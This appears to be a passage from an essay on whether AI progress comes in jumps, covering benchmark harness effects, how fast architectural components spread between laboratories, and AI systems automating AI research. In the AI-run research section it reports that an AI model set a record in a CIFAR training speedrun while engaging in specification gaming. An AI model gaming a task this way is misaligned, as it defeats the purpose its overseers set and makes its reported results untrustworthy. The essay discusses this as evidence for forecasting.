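People in this debate often confuse continuity in design with continuity in performance. Performance can jump even when developers change a design in small steps, and it can stay on its earlier trend even when they abandon the design altogether.

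The first cars were only a little better for travel than the horses they replaced, even though cars were an entirely different technology. One explanation is that people develop a new technology on the side and adopt it when it becomes slightly better than the old one. The best available performance then rises smoothly despite the complete change in design. Language modeling may have followed this pattern in 2017. In an online debate about the limits of current AI, one participant noted that a graph of the best language-model scores has almost no visible break when transformers arrive, though the slope may change.

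Faster progress can matter as much as a sudden jump. AI Impacts found several cases in which the pace of progress changed at about the time of an important invention. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees per year until a new material appeared in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees per year afterward. If a new architecture doubled the pace of AI progress, capabilities would be one year ahead of the old trend after one year and three years ahead after three, without a sudden jump.

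The same participant gave even odds that another big architectural innovation would change only the slope. At a rate of one replacement every 12 years, those odds would imply about a 17 percent chance that a replacement causes a jump of any size within five years. Many of those jumps would be small.

A benchmark score can also jump without any change to the network. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports a case in which the official test software for an ARC benchmark discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and eventually deleted older actions from its context. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the history raised the model's score on the public tasks from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while the model produced a sixth as much output. The higher score came from ability the model already had, which the software had prevented it from using.

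A model's usefulness can jump even when its ability improves gradually. If a person has to check everything a model produces, improvements to the model can only lower the cost of a task to about the cost of paying that person. When the model becomes reliable enough to work unchecked, that remaining cost disappears almost at once. The final improvement in reliability might come from a component equivalent to only a few months of progress. Piecemeal change in the architecture is therefore weak evidence about how sudden the economic effects will be.

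### Shorter leads and shorter warnings

If a jump does happen, how quickly components spread affects who benefits and for how long. A tenfold gain at one company is worth 11 months of progress. Latent attention took 14 months to reach a large model from another laboratory, while sparse attention took five. With a five-month delay, the first company would lose most of its advantage before its next generation of models. Fast copying reduces the chance that one company gains lasting control, but it doesn't make the jump smaller.

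Publishing a new component also puts the new capability in more hands sooner. SwiGLU and RMSNorm were public for about two years before they appeared in a model near the largest size, so outsiders who read the papers had time to consider what the components might do. DeepSeek published latent attention together with a large model that already used it. If latent attention had been worth a factor of 100, governments and safety researchers would have had no advance notice.

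Companies copy only what they know about. GPT-4's design was secret, and its lead lasted much longer than five months. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. No model scored higher until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached 126.5 in February 2024, though the uncertainty in both scores is much larger than the difference between them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes GPT-4's time at the top as a record.

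GPT-4's long lead may have come from more compute and better data as much as from its architecture, but even well-funded laboratories took almost a year to close the gap. The fast spread of published components is therefore a poor guide to how long a secret advance would keep one company ahead. Gundlach and colleagues find that companies with larger compute budgets benefit more from scale-dependent gains, which would add to that lead.

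### AI-run research

All these estimates assume that people do the searching, but in 2026 AI systems began to do a large part of it. Clark (2026) reports in *Automating AI Research* that the vast majority of people he meets at leading laboratories now write code entirely through AI, and that this speeds up everyone working on AI research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic said in June that Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, with people making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Anthropic added that no AI system could yet design its own successor without human help.

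Most of the components in this history came from incremental work, so AI agents should be well suited to finding more of them. The best evidence comes from narrow contests with a clear score. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, three AI models tried to shorten the time needed to train an image classifier to 94 percent accuracy on one A100 GPU. Claude Fable 5 set a new record, but the title also mentions specification gaming, which means meeting a task's literal requirements while defeating its purpose. An automated search for components would need strict checks to exclude such results.

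Agents have done worse when asked to write whole research papers. MINT describes a test by CRUX, a Princeton evaluation project, in which researchers graded papers written by AI agents and rejected them.

These few results suggest that AI may speed up the search for small improvements before it finds a new architecture. That would steepen the trend without necessarily causing a jump. If agents helped algorithms improve ninefold a year instead of threefold, effective compute would grow 37-fold a year, and a 352-fold gain would equal 1.6 years of growth instead of 2.3. The evidence is only a few months old, though, and the models are improving quickly.

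Compute would still limit how fast the agents could work. Detecting a small gain can take more than a dozen training runs of each design, and a gain that depends on scale may not appear at all in small runs. Agents can write the code for a thousand designs in a day, but someone has to choose which ones get a large run. AI-run research may therefore favor piecemeal change even more than human research did, at least until the agents become good at predicting which designs will work at scale.

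A feedback loop could eventually make the distinction between a steep trend and a jump unimportant. Christiano describes a scenario in which AI first doubles the speed of AI research, doubles it again six months later, and again three months after that. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, the intervals would add up to

$$6 + 3 + 1.5 + \dots = 12 \text{ months}$$

Each step would differ little from the one before it, yet an unlimited number of doublings would fit into a year. Limits on compute and the time needed for experiments would eventually stop the series. AI Impacts notes that feedback loops are common but very rarely grow fast enough to dominate everything else. Whether this one could depends on how much of AI research is thinking and programming, which agents can speed up, and how much is waiting for training runs to finish.
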